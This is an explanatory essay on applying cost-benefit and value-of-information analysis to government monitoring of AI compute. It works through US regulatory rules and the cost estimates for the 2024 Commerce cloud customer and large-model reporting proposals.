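# Cost-benefit analysis as the basis for deciding which AI compute and activities to monitor or permit

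## What is being weighed, and how a cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis compares courses of action by adding up the costs and benefits of each, in money where possible, to find the one whose benefits most exceed its costs. Governments have long applied it to rules on pollution and product safety. It may also suit decisions about compute, the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask what the costs and benefits are of monitoring various kinds of compute and AI activities, and whether comparing them should be "the primary method" for deciding what to allow and what to monitor. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. These are two of about 400 questions in their research agenda, which does not answer them.

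Barnett and Scher expect AI development on its present course to end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, and they favour an international halt to work on the most advanced systems. They ask which AI compute and activities to monitor or permit as part of working out how governments would police that halt. A government that plans no halt and only wants to know who is renting ten thousand AI chips has to answer the same question. It will probably reach a different answer, since almost any monitoring seems worthwhile to someone who thinks catastrophe likely.

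### Compute, and why governments can watch it

AI developers run their models on specialised chips, many of them descendants of the graphics processors in gaming computers. A group of chips that works as a single system is a cluster, and the big clusters sit in data centres. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and total FLOP measures how much work went into a model. The two are easy to confuse, but simple multiplication connects them:

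total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the number of days could assume the chips ran at full speed and calculate that any training on them used at most about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

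Developers use compute for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text or other data. Post-training refines the model. Inference is the running of the finished model, often in many copies at once. A rule that covers only pre-training could miss a lot. Barnett and Scher point out that if a little post-training can make a harmless model dangerous, regulators should worry about even small amounts of compute. And if models come to learn continually while in use, inference may be the activity to monitor.

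In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects. Suppliers can refuse to provide them, and officials can count them and check the count. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Only a few firms dominate several stages of production, including chip design, fabrication and the making of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so an authority that wants to know where new chips go has few firms to ask.

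Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may sharply cut the compute that dangerous AI needs, that developers may spread their work over scattered or untracked chips, and that more countries may learn to make their own chips. A monitoring rule therefore tends to become less cost-effective over time, because the authority must either catch a shrinking share of the dangerous work or spend more to widen its coverage. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models, in military use for example, could pose major risks on little compute even today. Monitoring large clusters will not detect those models, however much the authority spends.

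### Four levels of treatment

Barnett and Scher suggest that governments might sort compute and activities into four levels: do not monitor, monitor but do not restrict, monitor with some restrictions, and prohibit. They do not say which compute or activities belong at each level. For illustration, a government might ignore gaming computers, require the owner of a large inference cluster to register it, allow a very large pre-training run only after safety tests, and ban some kind of training it considers too dangerous.

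Moving an activity from the first level to the second provides information about it, but takes staff time from operators and requires inspectors from the authority. Other costs are less visible. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information, and the concentration of power in whoever runs the system. The benefit is indirect, because a register of chips does not prevent accidents by itself. It helps if someone later makes a better decision because of it (economists call this the value of information), or if operators take more care because they know that officials can see them. If monitoring would change neither officials' decisions nor operators' behavior, it is not worth even a very small cost.

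Restriction prevents harm directly, and its main cost is the value of the work it delays or stops. Mistakes are also more serious than under a reporting rule, because a prohibition that mistakenly covers a harmless university laboratory ends its research, while a reporting rule would only require the laboratory to fill in some forms.

The costs and benefits of monitoring, however, are not separate from those of prohibition. An authority can enforce a prohibition only if it can detect violations, which usually means monitoring many clusters where nobody is violating anything. The cost of that monitoring should be counted as a cost of the prohibition. A government may also build monitoring now so that it can restrict AI development later. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" proposes putting the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development in place before anyone decides to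 use them. Much of the proposal's value depends on how likely that decision is.

### The steps of an analysis

*Regulatory Impact Analysis* is the official primer on cost-benefit analysis for US agencies. It comes from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft federal rules. The primer's nine steps can be applied to compute without much difficulty.

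An agency must first show why a rule is needed, usually by identifying a market failure. For AI, the obvious candidate is an externality, because much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. The agency then sets a baseline, which is its best forecast of the world without the rule. Over the life of a compute rule, the stock of chips will grow, algorithms will improve, and some companies will report things voluntarily or because another law requires it. The agency includes these changes in the baseline and counts only the effects its own rule adds.

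Analysts then pick a time horizon long enough to include the important effects but no longer than they can reasonably forecast. For AI, these requirements conflict, because the most important effects may be decades away and few people would defend a forecast of AI beyond several years.

The agency next sets out the options to compare. OIRA asks for at least three: the agency's preferred rule, a stricter one and a looser one. If a rule has several distinct parts, the agency should assess the costs and benefits of each part separately, so that a poorly justified customer check is not approved just because it is bundled with a well-justified chip registry. OIRA also generally prefers rules that specify a result over rules that specify a method. On that principle, a compute rule might require operators to be able to prove what a cluster was used for, but let them choose which device to use.

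The agency lists each option's consequences, including side effects. A central list of chip sites might help catch smugglers, an ancillary benefit, but a thief might also steal the list, which OIRA would class as a countervailing risk. Payments that only move money from one party to another are transfers, not costs. If a data centre pays the government a registration fee, the cost is the work of registering and of processing the registration.

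Putting money values on the consequences means asking what people would pay for a change, or what they would accept to put up with it. When the benefit is a lower chance of some disaster, the simplest estimate is

expected benefit = (chance without the rule − chance with the rule) × loss if the disaster happens

Costs usually come early and benefits late, so the agency discounts both to present values. With B and C for the benefits and costs in year t, and r for the discount rate,

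net benefit = sum over all years of (B − C) / (1 + r)^t

OIRA asks for results at discount rates of 7 per cent, which approximates the return on private capital, and 3 per cent, which approximates the rate at which savers trade present consumption against future consumption. Averting a $1 billion loss in 20 years' time is worth $554 million today at 3 per cent and $258 million at 7 per cent. If the loss is a century away, the figures are about $52 million and $1.2 million. OIRA concedes that discounting the welfare of future generations at such rates could create serious ethical problems, and it lets agencies test a lower rate, between 1 and 3 per cent, when a rule affects future generations. It also reports the objection that, at a rate of zero, any small but permanent improvement would justify any sacrifice now. Any assessment of a rule meant to prevent extinction has to deal with both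 problems.

Some effects, such as those on privacy, are hard to price. The agency should describe these and say how they affected its choice. If the main benefit is one of them, the agency can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, which is called break-even analysis. Finally, to account for uncertainty, the agency estimates costs and benefits in several plausible futures and presents a range along with its central estimate.

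### A small example

Suppose a government is considering whether to make data-centre operators report who uses their chips. Officials believe there is a 3 per cent chance each year of an AI accident that would cost $6 billion. They think reports from the largest sites would lower the chance to 2 per cent, which gives an expected benefit of 0.01 × $6 billion, or $60 million a year. Covering more sites would lower the chance further, but by less with each expansion. All the figures are invented, and those in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

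| Who must report | Total cost | Total benefit | Net benefit | Marginal cost | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Largest sites | 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Largest and medium sites | 40 | 105 | 65 | 30 | 45 |
| All sites | 110 | 126 | 16 | 70 | 21 |

The last two columns show the costs and benefits that each extension of the rule adds to the row above. Extending the rule to medium sites is worthwhile because it adds $45 million in benefits for another $30 million in costs. Extending it to small sites would cost $70 million more and add only $21 million in benefits, so that extension is not worth making. Comparison at the margin matters because the widest rule's total benefits still exceed its total costs, and an analyst who compared it only with having no rule would approve it.

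A different baseline changes these results. If the operators of the largest sites already filed the same reports under another law, the first $10 million of cost and the first $60 million of benefit would arise without the new rule, so neither would count in the analysis of that rule. Covering medium sites would then be worth $15 million a year, and covering all sites would lose $34 million.

The estimate of the risk matters even more. If reporting lowers the chance of an accident by only a tenth of what officials suppose, all three versions cost more than they save. If the accident would cost $60 billion rather than $6 billion, the best choice is to cover every site. Nobody has good data on either number, so the analysis can favor covering no sites or every site, depending on the estimates officials use. Most of the difficulty in applying the method to AI starts with this uncertainty.

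### The American rules

In the United States, President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) directs federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including not regulating, and to choose the approach that maximises net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. The order counts equity and the distribution of gains and losses as part of net benefits, so the test is not purely monetary. Another clause sets a lower standard, that benefits must "justify" costs. In the example above, covering all sites might meet the lower standard, but only the rule for the largest and medium sites maximises net benefits.

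The order binds agencies but not Congress, which can pass a law on compute without any such test. It requires closer review of "significant" rules, which under the 1993 text include those that may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A first rule on compute monitoring could qualify as novel even if it cost little. The order exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions, but it covers rules on importing and exporting non-defence goods, a category that on its face includes commercial AI chips.

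The detailed method is in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and rewrote in November 2023, so the version matters. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the draft revision, argues that the research literature had by then grown enough to warrant a substantial update. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new text set a default rate of 2 per cent for discounting future consumption, recommended a global point of view, and kept from the draft a recommendation on distributional weighting, which typically means counting a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

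In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The change is large for AI. At the 2023 circular's rate of 2 per cent, the $1 billion loss averted in 20 years would be worth $673 million today, more than two and a half times its value at 7 per cent. Under the 2003 approach, agencies also focus on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, so the main total would exclude the benefit to Europe of an American rule that prevented an AI disaster there.

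The same order added a second test. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from repeals must offset the new costs. From fiscal year 2026, each agency also has an annual limit on the net cost it may add. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, told agencies that Executive Order 12866 remains the primary order and that they must still weigh benefits. But the ten-for-one accounts include only costs and cost savings, discounted at 7 per cent. They would record the reporting rule for the largest and medium sites, which has a net benefit of $65 million a year, as a cost of $40 million. They would record its later repeal as a saving of up to $40 million, although the country would be $65 million a year worse off.

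Critics think the second test has displaced the first. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes the requirement as in effect replacing the benefit-cost test with a bare comparison of costs and savings. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. Clark would presumably reply that the duty to weigh benefits stands, and formally it does. The order has not stopped new rules altogether, either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reports 28 significant regulatory actions against 59 significant deregulatory ones. But an agency proposing a rule with large benefits and moderate costs now has to find offsets for those costs, and the size of the benefits does not help it do so.

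The order's exemption for national security might cover a compute rule, but Clark made it narrow. The agency must show, in a benefit-cost analysis, that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. If the rule has the force of law, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice and comment. A monitoring rule that went through notice and comment would apparently not qualify, even if security were its primary direct benefit.

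### Cost-effectiveness is a different question

Cost-effectiveness analysis is used to find the cheapest way to reach a goal that has already been chosen. Suppose a government has decided to verify the activity of every cluster above a certain size. It could send inspectors or fit devices to the chips, and the analyst would compare the cost per cluster verified. The analyst doesn't have to put a money value on a catastrophe, which is very useful in this field. But, as OIRA notes, only a comparison of money values can identify the option with the greatest net benefit. Cost per cluster doesn't show how many clusters are worth verifying, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

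Barnett and Scher lean towards cost-effectiveness analysis. They write that during a halt, governments should monitor the minimum amount of compute necessary to avoid the risks. This treats avoiding the risks as a fixed goal and leaves only the expense to minimise. But they also ask whether the regime should aim to prevent only extinction, or also the deaths of billions or millions of people. A lower cut-off brings more activities under the regime and costs more, and cost-effectiveness analysis cannot determine where the cut-off should be. Somebody has to weigh the extra harm prevented against the extra cost, or choose the cut-off on grounds other than costs and benefits.

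## Estimating what monitoring costs

Most of the direct cost of a monitoring rule is the time that people spend complying with it. Analysts estimate that cost by multiplication:

yearly cost = number of firms × tasks per firm × hours per task × cost of an hour

They then add a yearly share of any one-off expense, such as writing a new procedure. The arithmetic is simple, but many of the inputs are guesses. Two rules that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 show how much the guesses matter. One would have made cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, check the identity of their foreign customers. The other would have made companies report very large AI models and clusters to the government. Commerce had not finalised either rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

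### The cloud customer rule

Foreign hackers sometimes rent American servers for an attack and move to others before investigators can trace them. They might also rent compute to train AI models that help them. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a know-your-customer check in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

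Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have had to update their programmes every year, certify the updates to Commerce, and require the same checks from foreign resellers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with hacking.

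The bureau divided the cost among seven tasks. The totals below are yearly, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7 per cent.

| Task | Assumed work per firm | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a programme | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new accounts | 100 to 1,000 accounts, 20 minutes each | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
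| Updating the programme | 1 to 3 updates, 36 to 104 hours each | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying each year | 13 to 29 hours | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Teaching foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports on foreign resellers and AI training | 28 to 80 hours | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

For the account checks, the bureau doubled the average wage of an operations manager to cover benefits and overheads, which gave $118 an hour. At 20 minutes per check, each check costs about $39. For the low estimate, the bureau started with 25 firms and assumed that a fifth of them already had a suitable programme. The other 20 would each check 100 new accounts a year, for a total of about $78,000. In the high estimate, 1,837 firms would each check 1,000 accounts, for a total of $71.5 million.

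To spread a one-off cost over ten years at a discount rate r, the bureau in effect used this formula:

yearly cost = one-off cost × r / [(1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)^−10)]

Writing a programme takes 80 hours and costs $9,440, or $1,256 a year at a 7 per cent discount rate and $1,074 at 3 per cent. The whole rule costs between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year at 7 per cent, and between $270,672 and $170.9 million at 3 per cent. The bureau's headline range, $270,672 to $171.7 million, mistakenly combines the low end at 3 per cent with the high end at 7 per cent. The mistake makes little difference here because most of the costs recur every year, and the discount rate does not affect them. It could badly distort the range for a rule with large one-off costs, such as redesigning chips.

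### Where a 600-fold range comes from

At 7 per cent, the high estimate is about 620 times the low one. It assumes 73 times as many firms, and it assumes that each firm spends about 8.4 times as much. Combining the two assumptions in every way gives four totals:

| | 25 firms | 1,837 firms |
|---|---|---|
| $11,065 per firm | $0.28 million | $20.3 million |
| $93,473 per firm | $2.3 million | $171.7 million |

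The number of firms accounts for most of the range and is the weakest input. The Bureau of Industry and Security started with a core group of 25 providers. To get an upper bound, it added all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though it conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. The $171.7 million figure is therefore largely the cost of applying the rule to firms it would not cover.

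Cost per firm varies mainly because the bureau was unsure how many accounts a firm would check and how often it would revise its programme. Those two tasks make up 84 per cent of the high estimate. The account numbers look wrong in both the low and high estimates. The low estimate implies that the whole American cloud industry opens 2,000 new accounts a year that need checking, although four very large providers dominate the market and sell worldwide. Each of the four almost certainly opens far more than 1,000, so the high estimate has too few accounts per firm. It also has too many firms, which partly cancels out that error.

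Commerce could have narrowed this range in a few weeks by asking the largest providers how many foreign accounts they open and how many resellers they supply. Providers treat the number of resellers as a business secret, but an agency can collect such figures in confidence. These figures would have improved the estimate more than any refinement of the hourly wage.

### The providers' objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud firms, told Commerce that even the high estimate was far too low. It argued that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to cover web hosting and virtual private networks. Nearly 200 million websites are live at any time. If the rule led to 10 million checks a year, they would cost $390 million at the bureau's figure of $39 each.

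The coalition also doubted that providers could check only foreigners. A foreign hacker can claim to be American, so a provider would have to verify everyone to be sure. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the same point. The objection seems sound, because the number of checks depends on how many customers might be foreign, which is far more than the number who are.

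The coalition took its cost per check from a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a know-your-customer review cost between $500 and $4,500. At $500 a check, the bureau's high estimate for new accounts would rise from $71.5 million to about $920 million. But the comparison is weak, because the cloud rule required much less than the banks' reviews, which took 31 to 210 days each and occupied at least 500 people at nearly every bank. Cloud providers could verify identity with documents or by other means, and the bureau had left out national identity numbers because checking them would be too burdensome. Banking is perhaps more useful as a warning of how such duties can grow. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites an estimate that firms in the United States and Canada spend $61 billion a year on complying with rules against financial crime.

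The coalition's most damaging evidence was one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build an identity-checking system. The bureau's table has no line for software. Spread over ten years at 7 per cent, $1 million is about $133,000 a year, which is more than the bureau's high estimate of a firm's total cost. Some firms would pay less, because resellers could adopt their supplier's programme and providers with good security could apply for an exemption. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that providers already collect a wide range of customer data for billing and other purposes, much of which could support identity checks. The true figure could be nearer $10,000 or $1 million, depending on how much proof of identity the final rule would have required, which the bureau had largely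 left to the providers.

The rule's legal basis has since weakened. Its identity checks came from an executive order of January 2021, and its reports on AI training came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. But the president has extended the national emergency behind the identity checks through 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so Commerce could probably still revive that part of the rule.

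### The reporting rule for large models and clusters

The bureau's second proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered far fewer firms. It would have applied to Americans and American companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s). They would have reported these activities to the bureau every quarter, including any planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their security, the ownership of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of any safety tests. The proposal did not require safety tests, so the cost of testing does not belong in the estimate.

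The bureau counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all of them together. It gave no dollar figure or breakdown of the hours. The work would cost $590,000 a year at the $118 an hour the bureau used for managers in its analysis of the cloud rule, or $785,000 at the $157 an hour it used there for lawyers. Divided evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours and $39,000 to $52,000 each.

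The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, replied that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with a report due every quarter. That may well be right, since 333 hours a year allows only about two weeks of one person's time per report. But CCIA offered no number of its own, and the expense would be small next to that of training a model even if the bureau's estimate was too low by a factor of ten. Each company would then spend at most about half a million dollars a year. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million when the US government adopted that threshold in 2023, so a year of reporting would cost about half of 1 per cent as much as one run.

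CCIA also asked that companies report once or twice a year, have 60 days to answer questions, and be allowed simply to confirm that a model or cluster already reported is still in operation. Allowing such confirmations would save work and lose almost no information. Annual reporting would lose more, because a company that reported in January would list its plans only up to July, and the bureau would not learn of a training run planned and started in August until the following January.

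The bureau could have gotten better evidence on the hours by asking companies how long they took to answer a mandatory survey it sent in January 2024. The survey covered much the same subjects and went to companies that the bureau thought were developing such models.

The 600-fold range in the cloud rule's cost estimate is of little use to anyone choosing between policies, because the cloud rule could cost less than half as much as the reporting rule or more than 200 times as much. The reporting rule's estimate is also rough, but the rule would be cheap even if the estimate were far off, because so few companies cross the threshold. The bureau expected that number to grow, but it also planned to update the thresholds, which would hold the number down. The rule lost its basis when President Trump revoked Order 14110, and O'Keefe and Frazier, writing in January 2026, say it "would have required"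 reports.

### Costs that the estimates leave out

Both estimates count working hours and nothing else. For some rules the other costs will be larger.

Commenters on the cloud rule stressed privacy most. ITIF expected that customers would send providers scans of identity papers and that hackers would attack providers to get them. An analyst can estimate the expected loss from theft by multiplying the number of records by the yearly chance of a breach and the harm per record. With invented figures, if providers held 4 million records, the yearly chance of a breach was 1 per cent and each theft cost the victim $100, the expected loss would be $4 million a year.

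People may also dislike being watched even if nobody steals anything. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gives the example of people under repressive governments who depend on private networks and file storage, and who might lose access if they could not prove who they were. Analysts could estimate part of this harm from how customers behave. A provider could ask a random half of its new customers for identity papers and see how many more of them abandon the sign-up page than in the other half. Analysts could also compare foreign sign-ups at American and non-American providers before and after a rule. If foreign customers leave, the cost to the American provider is the profit it loses rather than the revenue, because it no longer has to pay to serve them. Neither method would measure what a dissident loses, so an analyst should describe that harm in words next to the total.

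How much privacy customers lose also depends on what the authority wants to know. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell from billing records and basic data on hardware use whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job consumed. Finding out what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would currently require access to its code and data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition contends that providers cannot tell whether a customer is training an AI model at all. That is believable for a small web host, but much less so for a company that rents tens of thousands of AI chips to one customer for three months. Still, Heim and colleagues say only that techniques for identifying training from billing and usage data are likely to be feasible, and somebody would have to pay to develop them and make them hard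 to evade.

Leaks of secrets matter more for the reporting rule. In the Federal Register notice, the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". It would have included how companies protect their model weights and what their testers had learned about a model's ability to help make biological weapons. In the same notice, the bureau told companies to email their quarterly notifications. CCIA wanted a more secure channel, limits on what the bureau collected and an explicit exemption from public-records requests. The law already barred the bureau from publishing the information unless the president found that withholding it would harm national defence, but that would not have prevented theft.

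The companies already hold this information, and thieves could steal it from them, so an analyst should count only the extra risk from a second copy in government hands. Suppose that copy adds a 1 in 200 chance each year of a leak that costs a company and the public $500 million. The expected cost is $2.5 million a year, at least three times the cost of the paperwork. The probability and the loss are both invented, but with numbers like these, a secure filing system could save more than a shorter form. To estimate the loss, an analyst could start with what a rival would pay for the secret, or with the revenue a company would lose if its lead shrank by several months.

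Small providers pay more per account because they have fewer accounts over which to spread the fixed cost of writing, updating and certifying their programmes. On the Bureau of Industry and Security's low assumptions, and leaving out the work with foreign resellers, a provider that opens 100 accounts a year would pay about $120 for each one, while a provider with a million accounts would pay about $39. About 99 per cent of the resellers in the high estimate have fewer than 500 employees. The bureau considered excluding small firms but decided against it because it thought hackers would then use them. It did not estimate how much the exclusion would save. An analysis should report costs by size of firm and as a share of revenue, and a later review should count how many small firms left the market.

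Open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify, may have nobody in a position to file the report. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* warns that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" a model that many people built together. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have affected few volunteer projects, since hardly any have $100 million to spend on training. The Center for Data Innovation (part of ITIF) also wants the rule to apply to models that perform well, whatever compute they used. That could increase the burden on the projects the center hopes to protect, because developers can calculate compute from their own records but have to run tests to measure performance. Analysts could measure the burden by tracking how many models and contributors open-source projects gain or lose after a rule begins,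 and by comparing projects just above the threshold with those just below it.

The seven tasks in the cloud rule's estimate include none of the government's own work. If officials spent one day a year on each of 1,837 programmes, Commerce would need about seven more staff. Reviewing the large-model reports would take another two or three staff if reading a report took as long as writing it. Their combined salaries would be small, but people who can judge a safety test on biological weapons are scarce, and an analyst should value their time by the work they would otherwise do. A specialised body costs more. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a standards board in an early version of a California bill on chatbots for children. ITIF doubted that any agency had the resources and expertise to analyse cloud providers' reports. If ITIF was right, companies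 would bear the full cost of reporting and the government would learn almost nothing.

Neither rule required new hardware. Some kinds of monitoring would, for example a device on each chip that records how the chip is used. The cost per chip would be

engineering cost ÷ number of chips + extra manufacturing cost + value of any lost speed

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a redesign costs $200 million and the company sells 5 million chips at $30,000 each. The engineering adds $40 to the cost of each chip, but if the device slows the chip by 1 per cent, the buyer loses about $300 of computing power. Because the design cost is spread over so many chips, even a slight loss of speed can outweigh it. An analyst would therefore need speed tests on a prototype as well as an engineer's cost estimate, and would have to add the cost of any delay in bringing the chip to market.

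### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

The bureau's estimates are based on people doing all the work. O'Keefe and Frazier, in their paper for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that AI systems will take over much of it. They expect AI to run safety tests on other models, watch for security incidents, file reports and correspond with regulators, which will make a given level of safety cheaper to achieve. They note that complying with the Obama administration's rules on power-station emissions turned out to cost far less than first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

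A government that relied on this forecast might impose an expensive rule too early. To avoid that, they propose "automatability triggers", clauses that keep a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example, in which all the numbers are placeholders, is a bill to punish anyone who exports a model's weights without authorisation, if the model cost more than $10 million in compute to train and would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to keep its false positive and false negative rates to no more than 1 per cent each, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that a person could check.

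A trigger is attractive because it limits the cost for every firm, whereas a compute threshold only ensures that the firms that pay are rich. A trigger would also give developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools. But O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools do, in which case the rule would start too late. They also expect it to be hard to define and measure how much a tool saves, and they warn that a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training signal to make a model better at engineering pathogens.

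The error rates in the example also cause problems. If 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, a system with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half the flagged models would be harmless. The false negative rate is even harder to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 of them without missing any. Nobody has 300 dangerous models, so unless the Secretary accepts weaker evidence, the rule might never take effect.

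Some costs would remain however good the tools became. O'Keefe and Frazier mention guarding a data centre, tests that need human participants, and any rule that makes a company wait for a fixed period. Automation would also do little to reduce the loss of privacy. If identity checks became almost free, providers and governments would probably run more of them and store more records. Cheaper AI also helps criminals forge the documents that providers must check.

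Automation would reduce the cost of the 2024 cloud rule much more than that of the 2024 reporting rule. The high estimate for the cloud rule, $171.7 million, is for routine office work, and AI that did nine-tenths of that work would cut the cost to about $17 million. The reporting rule would cost less than $1 million a year by the bureau's figures, so a trigger that delayed it until the tools were ready could save very little, and the government would have no reports on the largest models in the meantime.

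## Estimating what monitoring prevents

Monitoring reduces harm only if several things happen in turn. Somebody has to observe the dangerous activity, recognise that it is dangerous and act before the damage occurs, and the action then has to work. An analyst can write the benefit as a product:

yearly benefit = chance of a dangerous activity × P(observed) × P(recognised) × P(acted on in time) × P(action works) × harm

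Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone uses rented compute in a way that would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. With invented probabilities for two versions of a monitoring rule, the product looks like this:

| | Observed | Recognised | Acted on in time | Action works | All four | Yearly benefit |
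|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recognition | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 51.8% | $518 million |
| Poor recognition | 90% | 5% | 90% | 80% | 3.2% | $32 million |

The second rule loses 94 per cent of the value because officials see the activity but can rarely tell it from harmless work. Raising the share of observed cases they recognise from 5 to 15 per cent would add $65 million a year, while observing every case instead of 90 per cent of them would add less than $4 million.

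Recognition may well be the weak step in monitoring compute, since the billing data that Heim and colleagues describe can probably show that a customer is training a model but not what data went into it. Monitoring can also come too late. If quarterly reports left out future plans, a developer could start and finish a 90-day training run before officials heard of it.

The probabilities should describe the people who would do the damage, because they are rarely typical customers. A provider might correctly identify 99 per cent of its customers and still miss nearly every hacker. Before the 2024 draft of the cloud customer rule, some commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the rule would be ineffective because hackers know how to avoid identity checks. Other commenters wanted the checks applied widely, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. The two groups disagree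 about the chance of identifying a customer who is trying to hide, which an average over all customers does not measure.

### The value of information

The product above counts the harm that monitoring prevents and ignores the harmless work that officials stop by mistake. The value of information takes in both. It is the expected result of the best decision after observing something, minus the expected result of the best decision without observing it. With a for the action, s for what the monitor shows and v for the outcome in money,

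value of information = Σ P(s) × max over a of E[v(a) given s] − max over a of E[v(a)]

Suppose officials know that a large cluster is in use and think there is a 10 per cent chance that the work on it is dangerous. If they allow dangerous work, it causes $1 billion of harm. Stopping the work costs $200 million, whether or not it is dangerous. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Work is dangerous (10%) | Work is harmless (90%) | Expected loss |
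|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Stop it | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Find out first, then choose | 200 | 0 | 20 |

Without monitoring, the better choice is to allow the work and accept an expected loss of $100 million. A perfect monitor would cut the expected loss to $20 million, so it is worth up to $80 million.

If the law gave officials no power to stop the work, the monitor would be worth nothing, because the work would go ahead whatever the monitor showed and the expected loss would be $100 million with or without the monitor. The monitor would also be worth nothing if dangerous work caused only $150 million of harm, because stopping the work would cost more than that.

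Monitors make errors, and a bad enough monitor is worth nothing. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous work and 10 per cent of harmless work. About 47 per cent of alarms are then genuine, officials should act on them, and the monitor is worth $46 million. If it instead raises an alarm for half of all harmless work, only 15 per cent of alarms are genuine. Allowing the work after an alarm then has an expected loss of $151 million, which is less than the $200 million cost of stopping it. Officials should therefore ignore every alarm, so the monitor is worth nothing even though it still flags 80 per cent of dangerous work.

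Monitoring can also inform a decision made years later. Even if nobody acts on a register of chips this year, a legislature might use it next year to decide where to set a compute threshold. The same formula covers this case, but the analyst has to name the later decision and estimate the chance that the register would change it.

### Deterrence

Monitoring can also stop people from trying. This benefit is separate because it does not require officials to catch anyone in a particular case, as long as enough people think they might be caught. Let q be the product of the four probabilities, and let deterrence lower the yearly chance of a dangerous activity from P₀ to P₁. Then

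yearly benefit = harm × [P₀ − P₁ × (1 − q)]

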